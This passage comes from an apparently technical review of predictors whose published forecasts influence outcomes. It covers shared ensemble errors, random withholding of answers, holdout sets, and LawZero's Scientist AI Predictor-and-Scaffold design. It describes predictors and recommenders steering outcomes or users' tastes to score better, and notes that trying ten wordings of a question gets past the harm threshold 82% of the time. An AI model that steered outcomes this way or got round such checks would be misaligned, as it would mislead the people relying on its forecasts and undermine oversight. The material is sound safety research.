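A second test avoided this problem by using school mathematics questions with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each question, and for 41% of the questions at least one was correct. Selecting answers by their mean score across five reward models gave a correct answer 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single model. Taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement, and two more elaborate ways of weighting the models showed no improvement over the plain mean, though 120 test questions may be too few to detect a small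 one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared error in nine language models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding similar models could not raise this above 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

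Even unanimity was weak evidence. The nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) studies a problem closer to predicting how readers react. Zerhoudi had six language models simulate people in 12 countries answering 60 survey questions, then compared the results with real survey responses. The study estimated both the share of a country's people who choose an option and the difference in that share between two countries. An estimate counted as invalid if it was off by more than ten percentage points.

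The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. About two-thirds of that shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi compared two countries. Disagreement among the models was therefore a better guide to errors in the difference between two countries than to errors in the share for a single country. It was higher for an invalid difference than for a valid one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for single-country shares. For complete distributions of responses, where the models shared 94% of the error variance, the figure was 47%, which is no better than chance.

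Disagreement can be useful even when shared error is large. If researchers used it to pick the 20% of differences most in need of a human survey, the share of invalid ones among the remaining differences that the data could settle would fall from 63.7% to 54.8%. But of all the remaining differences, counting each one equally, only 24% were shown to be valid, 25% were invalid, and the data could not settle the other 51%.

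Zerhoudi also estimated each question's shared error from seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The disagreement between the models did not change, because the correction shifted all six models' predictions by the same amount.

A forecast's influence is the difference between what happens when people read it and what happens when they don't. If simulated readers are too optimistic by the same amount in both cases, the error cancels. But a counterfactual loss also needs the outcome's baseline, which is a single value rather than a difference, so a shared error in it does not cancel.

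### Causal models that agree on the wrong path

Ensemble members are especially likely to share an error when they have to divide influence between paths that the data can't separate. In the joint-training example, the model splits the coin's total influence of 0.2 between the readers' path, which the cut removes, and a computer program's path, which the cut leaves in place. The program's strength, k, is really 0, but the model can't learn this from the record if people read every answer.

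Suppose several members learn the two strengths by gradient descent, with the baseline held at 0.6. Both paths carry the same answer, so each training step changes both strengths equally. If the strengths start at random values near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the members' final values of k cluster around 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The true value is seven standard deviations away, although the members' close agreement makes the estimate look precise. Any one member would lead the predictor to answer about 0.69 instead of 0.60. A penalty on large coefficients removes the remaining disagreement between members.

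Differences in measurement quality can make the error larger. Suppose the designers measure readers' reactions with a noisy survey, while the program's log records each answer exactly. The log then predicts the coin better than the survey, although only the readers affect the coin. As the data grows, the ensemble's members converge on the same mistake, assigning the whole influence to the program, and the predictor answers 0.833, as if there were no cut. Training each member on a different random sample of the record doesn't help, because the survey is equally noisy in every sample.

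Ensembles can also miss the error when past forecasters knew something about each coin that wasn't recorded, because every member can mistake the forecasters' answers for causes of the outcome. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) therefore uses disagreement between members to measure only the uncertainty that comes from scarce data. To account for hidden causes, the researchers assume a limit on how strong those causes could be, since the data alone can't supply one, and compute the range of effects that the limit allows.

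### Building members that disagree

Designers can instead look for causal models that fit the data equally well but divide the influence as differently as possible. This is a form of partial identification, which computes the range of values that the data allow for a causal quantity. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) defines this range by the lowest and highest values among all causal models that reproduce the observed data.

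*Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022) gives a practical method that trains two networks to fit the data, one while making the quantity as large as possible and the other while making it as small as possible. For the coin, the quantity would be the chance of heads after the cut. If neither path can have a negative strength, the first network ends with k at 0.2 and the second with k at 0. For a published answer of 0.75, they compute chances of 0.75 and 0.60. That gap is 15 percentage points, while the ensemble members that differed only by seed had a standard deviation of about one point.

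Joint training also pushes k to 0.2, but here the designers train a model at the other end of the range as well. They can then optimize for the worst case over the range, or treat a large gap between the two models as a reason not to publish an answer.

The method must balance fitting the data against pushing the two models apart. In the 2022 experiments, the fitting term tended to outweigh the term that separates the models when the networks had to match more datasets. The models may then stop short of the true ends of the range, making the estimated range too narrow. If the separating term is too strong, the models no longer fit the data.

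*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a method that needs less computation and gives one network several output layers. All of them must fit the labelled examples, but training also rewards them for disagreeing on unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the network. A predictor's designers could use questions with hidden answers as the unlabelled examples, without needing to know the outcomes. The disagreement should reveal that the labelled data allow more than one answer, but the method isn't designed to find the full range of answers they allow.

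Bellot and Dhir train a single network on many artificial causal models to estimate the range for new data in milliseconds. The artificial models must include every kind that could have produced the data, or the range may leave out the true value. In their tests with two yes-or-no variables, the average width of the range fell only from 0.70 to 0.63 as observations rose from 10 to 400. Most of the uncertainty came from not knowing the causal structure, which more observations of the same kind could not resolve.

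Such ranges can be too wide to be useful. Suppose 1% of answers went unread for reasons nobody recorded, and 60% of the coins in those cases landed heads. People may have ignored only forecasts about unusual coins. Without further assumptions, the chance of heads if every answer went unread could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%, because the record doesn't show how the other 99% of coins would have landed if their answers had gone unread.

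Assumptions narrow an ensemble's range, but every member then shares them. *Consistency of Neural Causal Partial Identification* (2024) considers only models that respect a given causal graph. Suppose the graph omits a betting market that carries half of the answer's influence on the coin, so the cut misses it. Both extreme models then assign all the influence to the readers and compute a 0.60 chance of heads after the cut for every answer q. They agree exactly, although the real chance is 0.6 + 0.1q.

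The ensemble's members can also share a mistake about unread answers, such as treating them like answers of zero. Designers can vary the causal graph and the treatment of unread answers from member to member, but every member will lack a causal path that nobody has thought of.

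## How can the model be checked against reality?

Designers can detect an error that all the candidate models share only by comparing a model with what actually happens. For a predictor with a counterfactual loss, this means comparing the loss computed in the causal model with the real counterfactual loss for the same answers. Designers can measure the real loss only on unread answers. If the predictor is exploiting the model, the gap between the two losses widens as training continues.

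In the joint-training example, the gap starts at zero. It reaches 0.026 when the model assigns half of the readers' influence to the wrong path, and 0.111 when it assigns all of it. Checking published answers would detect none of the 0.111 gap, because the real loss on those answers equals the computed loss.

The gap can widen even when training is doing no harm. The table again uses the mistaken model that gives the unread coin a 0.675 chance of heads, with a predictor that starts at 0.50.

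| Answer | Computed loss | Real counterfactual loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0.015 |
| 0.675 | 0.219 | 0.246 | 0.026 |

The gap already opens between 0.50 and 0.60, while the answer is still improving, so designers need to track the real loss as well as the gap.

### Hiding a random share of the answers

The test has four steps:

1. The predictor answers a question.
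2. A random draw decides whether people see the answer. In a small share of cases, nobody does.
3. Once the outcome arrives, designers score the unread answer and compare the average score with the loss that the model computed.
4. They also compare the outcomes with those of similar questions whose answers people read.

The draw that decides which answers to hide comes after the answers are given, so that the predictor can't treat test questions differently. It has to be random so that the questions with hidden answers are similar to the rest. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, explain that an ordinary predictor gives high answers to some cases and low answers to others because the cases differ, so their outcomes would differ even if no answer had any influence. Their own test assigns yes-or-no predictions at random and checks whether the outcomes differ between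 the two groups. Unlike hiding answers, this doesn't test the effect of giving an answer instead of none.

Evidence of exploitation comes from the comparison with the model. Comparing read with unread questions measures only influence. A faultless predictor that publishes 0.60 raises the coin's probability from 60% to 72%, so its read and unread groups differ by 12 points even though it isn't steering.

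That comparison must use the chance of heads that entered the loss. Suppose the model wrongly attributes all the influence to the betting market, a path that the cut leaves in place. Its prediction for the case where nobody sees the answer is 0.60, which is correct, so checking that prediction would miss the error. But the loss used 0.767, because it left the market's path open, and comparing that figure with the outcomes for unread answers reveals the error.

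Designers should never train the predictor on the test results, because these unread answers are the only independent evidence about the model. Training on them would remove the errors that appear in this sample and leave the others, so the test would be too favourable. The same happens if designers try many versions and keep whichever scores best on the same answers. Training on unread answers isn't harmful in itself, and the counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke learns from nothing else. But if designers also want unread answers for fitting the causal model, they need a separate set.

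### How many unread answers are enough?

A common standard is a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference, and detects a real difference 80% of the time. With two groups of equal size, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of heads with and without readers. The factor 7.85 follows from the two percentages.

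| Case | Heads if read | Heads if unread | Cases per group | Total questions if 1% go unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer of 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.600 | 120 | 7,000 |
| Answer of 0.60 | 0.720 | 0.600 | 240 | 13,000 |
| Influence of only 0.02 | 0.620 | 0.600 | 9,300 | 480,000 |

Halving the influence roughly quadruples the required sample size. In the last column, the group of read answers is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty, so the number of unread answers needed in the first row falls from 120 to about 70.

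Checking the model takes fewer cases because its computed chance is a fixed number. If the model computes 0.767 and the true chance is 0.60, about 55 unread answers are enough to show the error. If it misroutes only half of the influence and computes 0.669, the check takes about 380.

Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a formula that gives about half as many cases per group, 60 for the first row and 4,600 for the last. It gives the sample size at which the expected result just reaches the threshold for significance. A team that relied on it would miss a real influence about half the time, because chance variation would put the result below the threshold.

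They call the influences that are too weak to detect with a given budget "regions of indistinguishability". These can be large in practice. One case study used records from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position made a detectable difference in the complete data for men's items. But the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records, and in only 9% of samples of 10,000, because the effect was tiny and clicks were very rare. This is better evidence about sample sizes than about predictors, since a position on a page isn't a forecast.

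The test also assumes that influence works the same way in every case. Suppose half of all questions get an answer of 0.80 and half get 0.20, and publication moves the probability of each outcome ten percentage points towards its answer. The shifts cancel and the overall frequency doesn't change, so a test on all the questions together would miss the influence. Comparing questions with similar answers avoids this, but each group then needs its own sample.

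### When the sample never arrives

Suppose a country has 200 banks, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a published warning halves that chance. Detecting this effect takes about 4,700 bank-years with warnings and the same number without. If half of the warnings were withheld, the test would last 47 years, and about 23 banks would fail that a warning would have saved.

There is no sample for a question that comes up only once. Designers can test the model on questions they consider similar, but they must judge whether those are similar enough. When outcomes are slow, the predictor may have changed by the time the results arrive.

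An easier test of the model's baseline uses past questions whose outcomes occurred before anyone published forecasts. But these questions can't show how people react to the predictor's current answers. A model may pass while all the answers lie between 0.70 and 0.80, then fail once training moves them to 0.833. A predictor that writes explanations may also find wording that persuades readers more than anything in the record. Withholding therefore has to continue for as long as the predictor keeps changing.

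If designers can't withhold answers, they can sometimes estimate the answers' influence from ordinary records. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that recorded predictions don't generally suffice for this, but identifies conditions under which they do. One condition is that the predictions come in steps while the cases vary smoothly. For example, if a system rounds its forecasts to the nearest 0.10, cases with unrounded forecasts just below and just above 0.75 are almost identical, but people read 0.70 for one and 0.80 for the other. A jump in the outcomes at 0.75 therefore reveals influence. For the coin, the jump would be two percentage points, and detecting it would take about 7,400 cases on each side. The result compares two published answers, so it doesn't show what would happen if the system gave no answer.

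### Refitting the model on fresh data

Reinforcement learning researchers usually correct a learned model by refitting it on real data from the improved policy. Jiang and colleagues refitted their video model only once, whereas older model-based methods refit theirs constantly.

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a real robot arm with two tasks: placing a cup on a plate and pushing a cube into a dustpan.

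| Policy | Cup | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in a model | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Trained in the first model | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Trained in the refitted model | 50.0% | 53.3% |

The second round of training restarted from the original policy, so the last row isn't the result of training the same policy for longer. But each percentage comes from only 30 attempts. Refitting raised the total from 23 to 31 successes in 60 attempts, which could be due to chance. The refitted model also had more data, and it wasn't compared with a model fitted to the same amount of data from the old policy.

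The robot's behaviour is more informative. In the first round, the policy learned to move in front of the cube because the model predicted such movements inaccurately. Liu and colleagues then added recordings of this policy to the data and refitted the model. The policy trained in the refitted model was more precise.

They also found that the model needs failures in its training data. Their data included near misses, in which the robot fails by a small margin. In a real-robot test, the model's video showed the correct outcome 90% of the time, compared with only 54% when the model was trained without near misses.

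### Why fresh data can mislead a predictor

A predictor's new data come from cases where people have read its answers, so refitting the model on them can make it worse. This happened in the coin example, where the baseline drifted from 0.60 to 0.75. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes getting unbiased data as a key challenge once a model starts to influence outcomes.

Medicine has the same problem with risk scores. Patients with high scores get treatment that lowers their risk, so a score refitted on their records underestimates the risk without that treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients as usual, and the designers fit the next score to this group alone. Unlike the test described above,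 this method trains on the cases that no prediction influenced, so checking the new score would require another group.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that there is generally no substitute for observing how patients fare without the score in use. Records collected while it is in use don't determine this. Patients who got a score but no treatment aren't a substitute either, since doctors may have had reasons for leaving them untreated.

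Patients in the holdout set miss the benefit of the score, but a small set produces a poor score for everyone else. The total cost for N patients, n of them in the holdout set, is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was fitted to n others. The researchers applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best holdout set has about 10,300 patients, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,300, with almost the same number of expected cases. They didn't have the original patient data, so they worked from published figures and synthetic data.

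They concede that withholding a score looks ethically doubtful, but argue that without a holdout set the whole population gets worse scores. This argument fails where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable. It is also weaker for forecasts that are rarely needed, because few later users benefit from the data gained by withholding answers.

Hidden answers can also leak: doctors who see many scores may learn their pattern and apply it to patients whose scores are hidden. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning different doctors to patients with hidden scores and patients with visible ones. Investors who read a predictor's forecasts for 99 banks may likewise guess its forecast for the hundredth, but separating investors in this way would be much harder.

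### A learned counterfactual for recommendations

The closest worked example of a counterfactual computed in a learned model comes from recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted a recommender that engages users without pushing their tastes in an unnatural direction. They defined the default as how tastes would change under random recommendations.

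Each simulated user's taste was a direction on a circle, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably than others, which made them easier to engage. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement drove users towards the most predictable tastes, while under random recommendations most users drifted the other way. This recommender is much like the predictor that gains by making the coin more lopsided.

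The method has four steps:

1. Record users' choices under earlier recommenders. The data had 10,000 sequences of ten choices.
2. Train a neural network to predict each user's next taste. Nobody observes tastes, so an assumed choice model converts the predicted taste into a probability for each choice, and training fits these probabilities to the recorded choices.
3. Use the network to simulate users' tastes under a new recommender and under random recommendations.
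4. Train the new recommender on these simulated users. Its score is the sum of how well the chosen items match the user's current taste, the initial taste, and the taste the user would have had under random recommendations.

The first part of this score still rewards the recommender for making tastes easier to satisfy, although the other two parts penalize it for doing so. A counterfactual loss would drop the first part.

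On new sequences, the network estimated tastes about as well as an exact calculation using the simulation's true rules. It also closely reproduced how a population's tastes shift under random recommendations. It did somewhat worse at estimating what a particular user's taste would have been, and that task is closer to what a counterfactual loss requires.

However, the data were favourable because about 40% of the recorded recommendations were exactly what the random recommender would have shown. For a predictor, this would be like a record in which nobody read 40% of the answers.

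Carroll and colleagues also tested a wrong choice model, which misjudged how predictably users with different tastes choose. The estimates stayed close to the exact calculation but got worse as the model's errors grew. A wrong choice model also predicted users' choices less accurately, which designers could notice with real users. But the researchers acknowledge that users with different tastes can make the same choices, and then it's impossible to tell from their choices which estimate is right. They didn't test recommenders trained with the wrong choice model.

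The table compares the learned model's scores with the true ones for two recommenders trained inside the model.

| Score | Engagement only: model | Engagement only: true | With penalty: model | With penalty: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with current taste | 6.49 | 6.40 | 5.78 | 5.48 |
| Match with initial taste | −0.80 | −1.24 | 4.94 | 5.61 |
| Match with taste under random recommendations | 1.48 | −1.83 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
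| Sum | 7.17 | 3.36 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

For the recommender trained only on engagement, the model overestimated the sum by more than double. That recommender was optimizing only the first row, where the model was almost exactly right, so this isn't exploitation in the strict sense. The large error is in the third row, the counterfactual one. A model can therefore be accurate about what users do and badly wrong about what they would have wanted otherwise. The penalized recommender did optimize the sum, but the model slightly underestimated it, so there is no sign of exploitation there either. The penalty reduced engagement from 6.40 to 5.48.

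With real users, designers could check such a model only against the users' choices. They could show random recommendations to a randomly selected group and compare the group's clicks with the model's predictions. The random recommendations would serve the same purpose as an unread answer. Carroll and colleagues expect real tastes to change in more complicated ways than simulated ones, so the model might need much more data, and more varied data, to pass this check.

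## Can a predictor be trained without optimizing through a model of its own effects?

A counterfactual loss scores each answer on an outcome computed in a causal model, so training searches for answers that do well in that model. Designers could avoid this search by asking a predictor about the effects of its answers but never rewarding it for those effects. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design. The design is part of Scientist AI, a project at the research organisation LawZero to build a system that predicts well but has no goals of its own. The paper contains requirements, arguments and proofs, but no experiments.

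### Asking about effects without rewarding them

The Predictor estimates the probability of a statement in a given context. It learns from a fixed set of records, each either an established fact, such as a measurement, or the fact that somebody said something. If a newspaper says a bank is sound, the data records only that the newspaper said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by updating a broad prior over causal models on the records. The training loss must reach its minimum at the posterior and nowhere else.

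The Predictor must also answer questions such as "how probable is heads if the system releases the answer q?" It treats the release as an intervention, so q can change its estimates of later events but not of earlier ones. A predictor trained this way wouldn't treat its own answer as evidence about which type of coin it is predicting.

For the coin whose chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2q, the correct answer is 0.72 when q is 0.60 and 0.767 when q is 0.833. A more lopsided coin is still easier to predict, but q is now given in the question, so the Predictor can't lower its loss by choosing q. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach and explicitly rules out training for anticipated future performance, "as in model-based planning".

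Bengio and colleagues apply the ban to the whole training process. No loss, update rule or choice of checkpoint may favour a Predictor because of what its answers cause or would cause. Designers may add later observations of a released answer's effects to the dataset for a future training run, but the current run never uses them.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest a way to keep questions about the future from distorting the causal model. One part of the loss fits beliefs about causes to the records. Another part extends those beliefs to future events, and a stop-gradient prevents this second part from changing them. In the joint-training example, the loss fell when the model assigned more influence to a path that the cut left open. Here, that change would move the Predictor away from the posterior and raise its loss. They have not yet analysed whether this construction meets their formal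 condition, consequence-invariance.

A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when we swap possible futures that the prior treats as equally likely and leave the past unchanged. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this symmetry, and they require the training process to respect it too.

Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the released forecast, provided the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could therefore hold the number near 5 by forecasting 3/4 below 5 and 1/4 above it, without losing any accuracy. Consequence-invariance excludes this steering, because the symmetry between up and down requires the forecasts at 2 and −2 to add up to 1, and here both are 3/4. But it permits a predictor that steers the number towards 0, because swapping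 up and down leaves that behaviour unchanged.

### Honest errors

The paper's guarantee is relative to the posterior, which can be wrong if the data are too limited or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues leave harm from such errors out of scope. If people read every past answer, and all the answers were between 0.70 and 0.80, the data contain little evidence about what happens when the system gives no answer. The posterior probability of heads might then be 0.675 instead of 0.60, and a perfectly trained Predictor would also give 0.675. Training doesn't push the Predictor towards this error, but it doesn't correct it either.

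Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the Predictor some evidence by creating small artificial situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the data. Learning from these results depends on another of the proposal's requirements, that every future event follows the same causal mechanism as some past event. That assumption is reasonable for physics but less obvious for investors responding to a forecaster unlike any they have dealt with before. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating "if you were to output q" questions is an open problem.

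### Choosing what to release

Code outside the Predictor, called the Scaffold, decides which answers people see:

1. It looks for a self-consistent answer, meaning a value q that the Predictor still endorses on the assumption that the system releases q. For the coin, this is 0.75.
2. If there are several, it picks one by an explicit, audited rule, such as the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, it can take the value that comes closest.
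3. It asks the Predictor how likely a specified harmful event is if the system releases the answer, and how likely it is if the system releases nothing. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by a set threshold or more.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the user gets no answer.

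*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had already warned that even a pure predictor may be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. The new design moves that choice into code that people can inspect. But the code still picks the answer that the model estimates will do the least harm, so the optimizer's curse applies, and that answer tends to do more harm than estimated.

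The threshold has a similar effect. Suppose each answer in a batch would really raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5, the threshold is 0.4, and the Predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. About 16% of the answers pass, and their estimated rise averages only 0.35. Someone who tries ten wordings of one question, each with an independent error, gets an answer 82% of the time, though the paper leaves adversarial questions out of scope. This selection is still much weaker than training pressure, because the Scaffold compares only a few candidates and nothing trains the Predictor to get its answers past the threshold.

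The third step also depends on the unread case. Suppose heads is the harmful event. Releasing the answer 0.75 raises its chance from 0.60 to 0.75, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds. The mistaken model from earlier sections, with a baseline of 0.675 and an influence of 0.1, also predicts 0.75 after release, but estimates a rise of only 0.37 in the log-odds. With a threshold of 0.5, the Scaffold would release an answer that it should withhold.

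Withheld answers provide real data about what happens when no answer is given. However, the Scaffold withholds answers with high estimated harm, so these cases are not a random sample. Designers would still need to withhold some answers at random. They would also benefit from a second source of harm estimates, because the same Predictor supplies both the answer and the estimate of its harm. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

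### How far the rarity argument reaches

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, with the Scaffold's safeguard in place, raises the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit compared with never answering. Their theorem is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

When randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

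The proof only adds up the groups, so its result depends entirely on C and R, and nobody can compute either in practice. Adversarial testing could show that R is larger than hoped, but it can't prove that R is small.

They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that does severe harm only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

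Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in a causal model are often far from independent. If the model underestimates how strongly vulnerable users react to the chatbot, that one mistake could make all 10,000 judgements wrong, and the share of dangerous predictors could be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that dangerous predictors need not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors vary widely with little increase in loss.

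The theorem doesn't cover errors in the posterior, because it measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities. If the posterior puts the silent coin at 0.675, releasing 0.75 counts as a rise of 0.37 in log-odds, and with a limit of 0.5 the theorem would classify the Predictor as safe. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the posterior, used with the safeguard, keeps total harm within the limit. This assumption can fail even if each release looks harmless. If 100 releases each add 0.02 to the log-odds of harm, a 1% chance of harm becomes about 7%.

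The argument therefore addresses the risk that training produces a predictor with a hidden, coordinated pattern of errors. It offers little protection against an ordinary mistake about readers' reactions that the Scaffold then relies on.

That gap would matter more if the Scaffold used the Predictor to choose actions. The Scaffold would then be planning inside a learned model, and a wide search could exploit the model's errors much as reinforcement learning does. The paper does not cover the safety of such agents. The podcaster Wiblin says Bengio has extended the design in new research and believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

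### An interval instead of a number

Heitzig objects that if an oracle's answer is predicted on the assumption that nobody will read it, it describes a world its reader is not in. Anyone who asks an oracle a question already knows that they will read the reply, so the assumption is false from the start. Heitzig adds that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do. On this view, designers should remove the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers but still let its answers influence people.

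Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead. The set must contain exactly the outcomes that could follow if readers adopted and acted on some part of it. Several sets may qualify, so the oracle always reports the smallest and cannot choose among them.

For a yes-or-no question, Heitzig suggests letting the oracle report only an interval of probabilities. The oracle first calculates the chance of the event if it refuses to answer. It then calculates the chance if it announced that value, then the chance if it announced the result, and so on. For the coin, the values rise from 0.60 towards 0.75, as they do under plain retraining, but the oracle computes them before releasing anything. It then reports "0.60 to 0.75". Whichever value in the interval readers adopt, the chance of heads ends up between 0.72 and 0.75, so the report remains true.

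Heitzig proves that this shortcut works if higher announcements never make the event less likely, and if announcing a range provokes only reactions that its individual values would provoke.

The oracle still needs a model of reactions to its answers, and a more demanding one, because it has to estimate what would follow from every candidate answer, including a refusal and ranges that nobody has ever announced. Only the answer it gives is tested against an outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate what would follow from the others.

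A small error in the model can change the reported interval completely. In the founder's example, 0.1 and 0.9 are stable self-consistent answers and 0.8 is an unstable one. If the model's estimate of her chance of success after a refusal is 0.79, the interval is 0.10 to 0.79, but if the estimate is 0.81, the interval is 0.81 to 0.90. Heitzig also describes a variant that includes every self-consistent answer. Its interval would be 0.10 to 0.90 in both cases, which is more robust, but the founder learns very little from it.

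Heitzig suggests using ranges in the Scaffold's harm check too, and basing the decision on the highest plausible harm, which is a form of pessimism. If the silent coin's chance of heads could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.675, the highest plausible rise in log-odds is 0.69, and the Scaffold would correctly withhold the answer.

### The same error in each design

The table shows what each design does with the correct model of the coin and with four wrong ones. Heads is again the harmful event in the estimated rise in harm.

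| Causal model | Answer under a counterfactual loss | Self-consistent answer | Estimated rise in log-odds of harm | Heitzig's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Baseline 0.675, influence 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.750 | 0.37 | 0.675 to 0.75 |
| Half the influence misrouted past the cut | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Baseline 0.90, influence −0.2 | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.72 to 0.90 |
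| Baseline 0.625, influence 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.31 | 0.625 to 0.694 |

Misrouting affects only the counterfactual loss, because the other designs use the total influence without dividing it between paths. Each model with a wrong baseline gives a wrong counterfactual answer, a wrong estimate of harm and an interval with at least one wrong end.

The self-consistent answer is correct in the first four rows because those models all predict the right chance of heads when people read an answer of 0.75. The last model matches a record of answers near 0.25, so its self-consistent answer is wrong. Publishing that answer exposes the error, because the coin lands heads 73.9% of the time instead of the predicted 69.4%, and about 390 tosses are enough to show the difference at two standard errors. Publishing a counterfactual answer does not test the baseline in this way.

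The self-consistent answer is easier to check because it answers a different question. The Predictor can also estimate the chance of heads without influence by considering what happens if the system releases nothing. With the model in the second row, that estimate would be 0.675, the same as from a predictor trained on a counterfactual loss with an intact cut. The Predictor's advantage is that its training does not favor making the error larger, whereas joint training on a counterfactual loss could push the baseline to 1.
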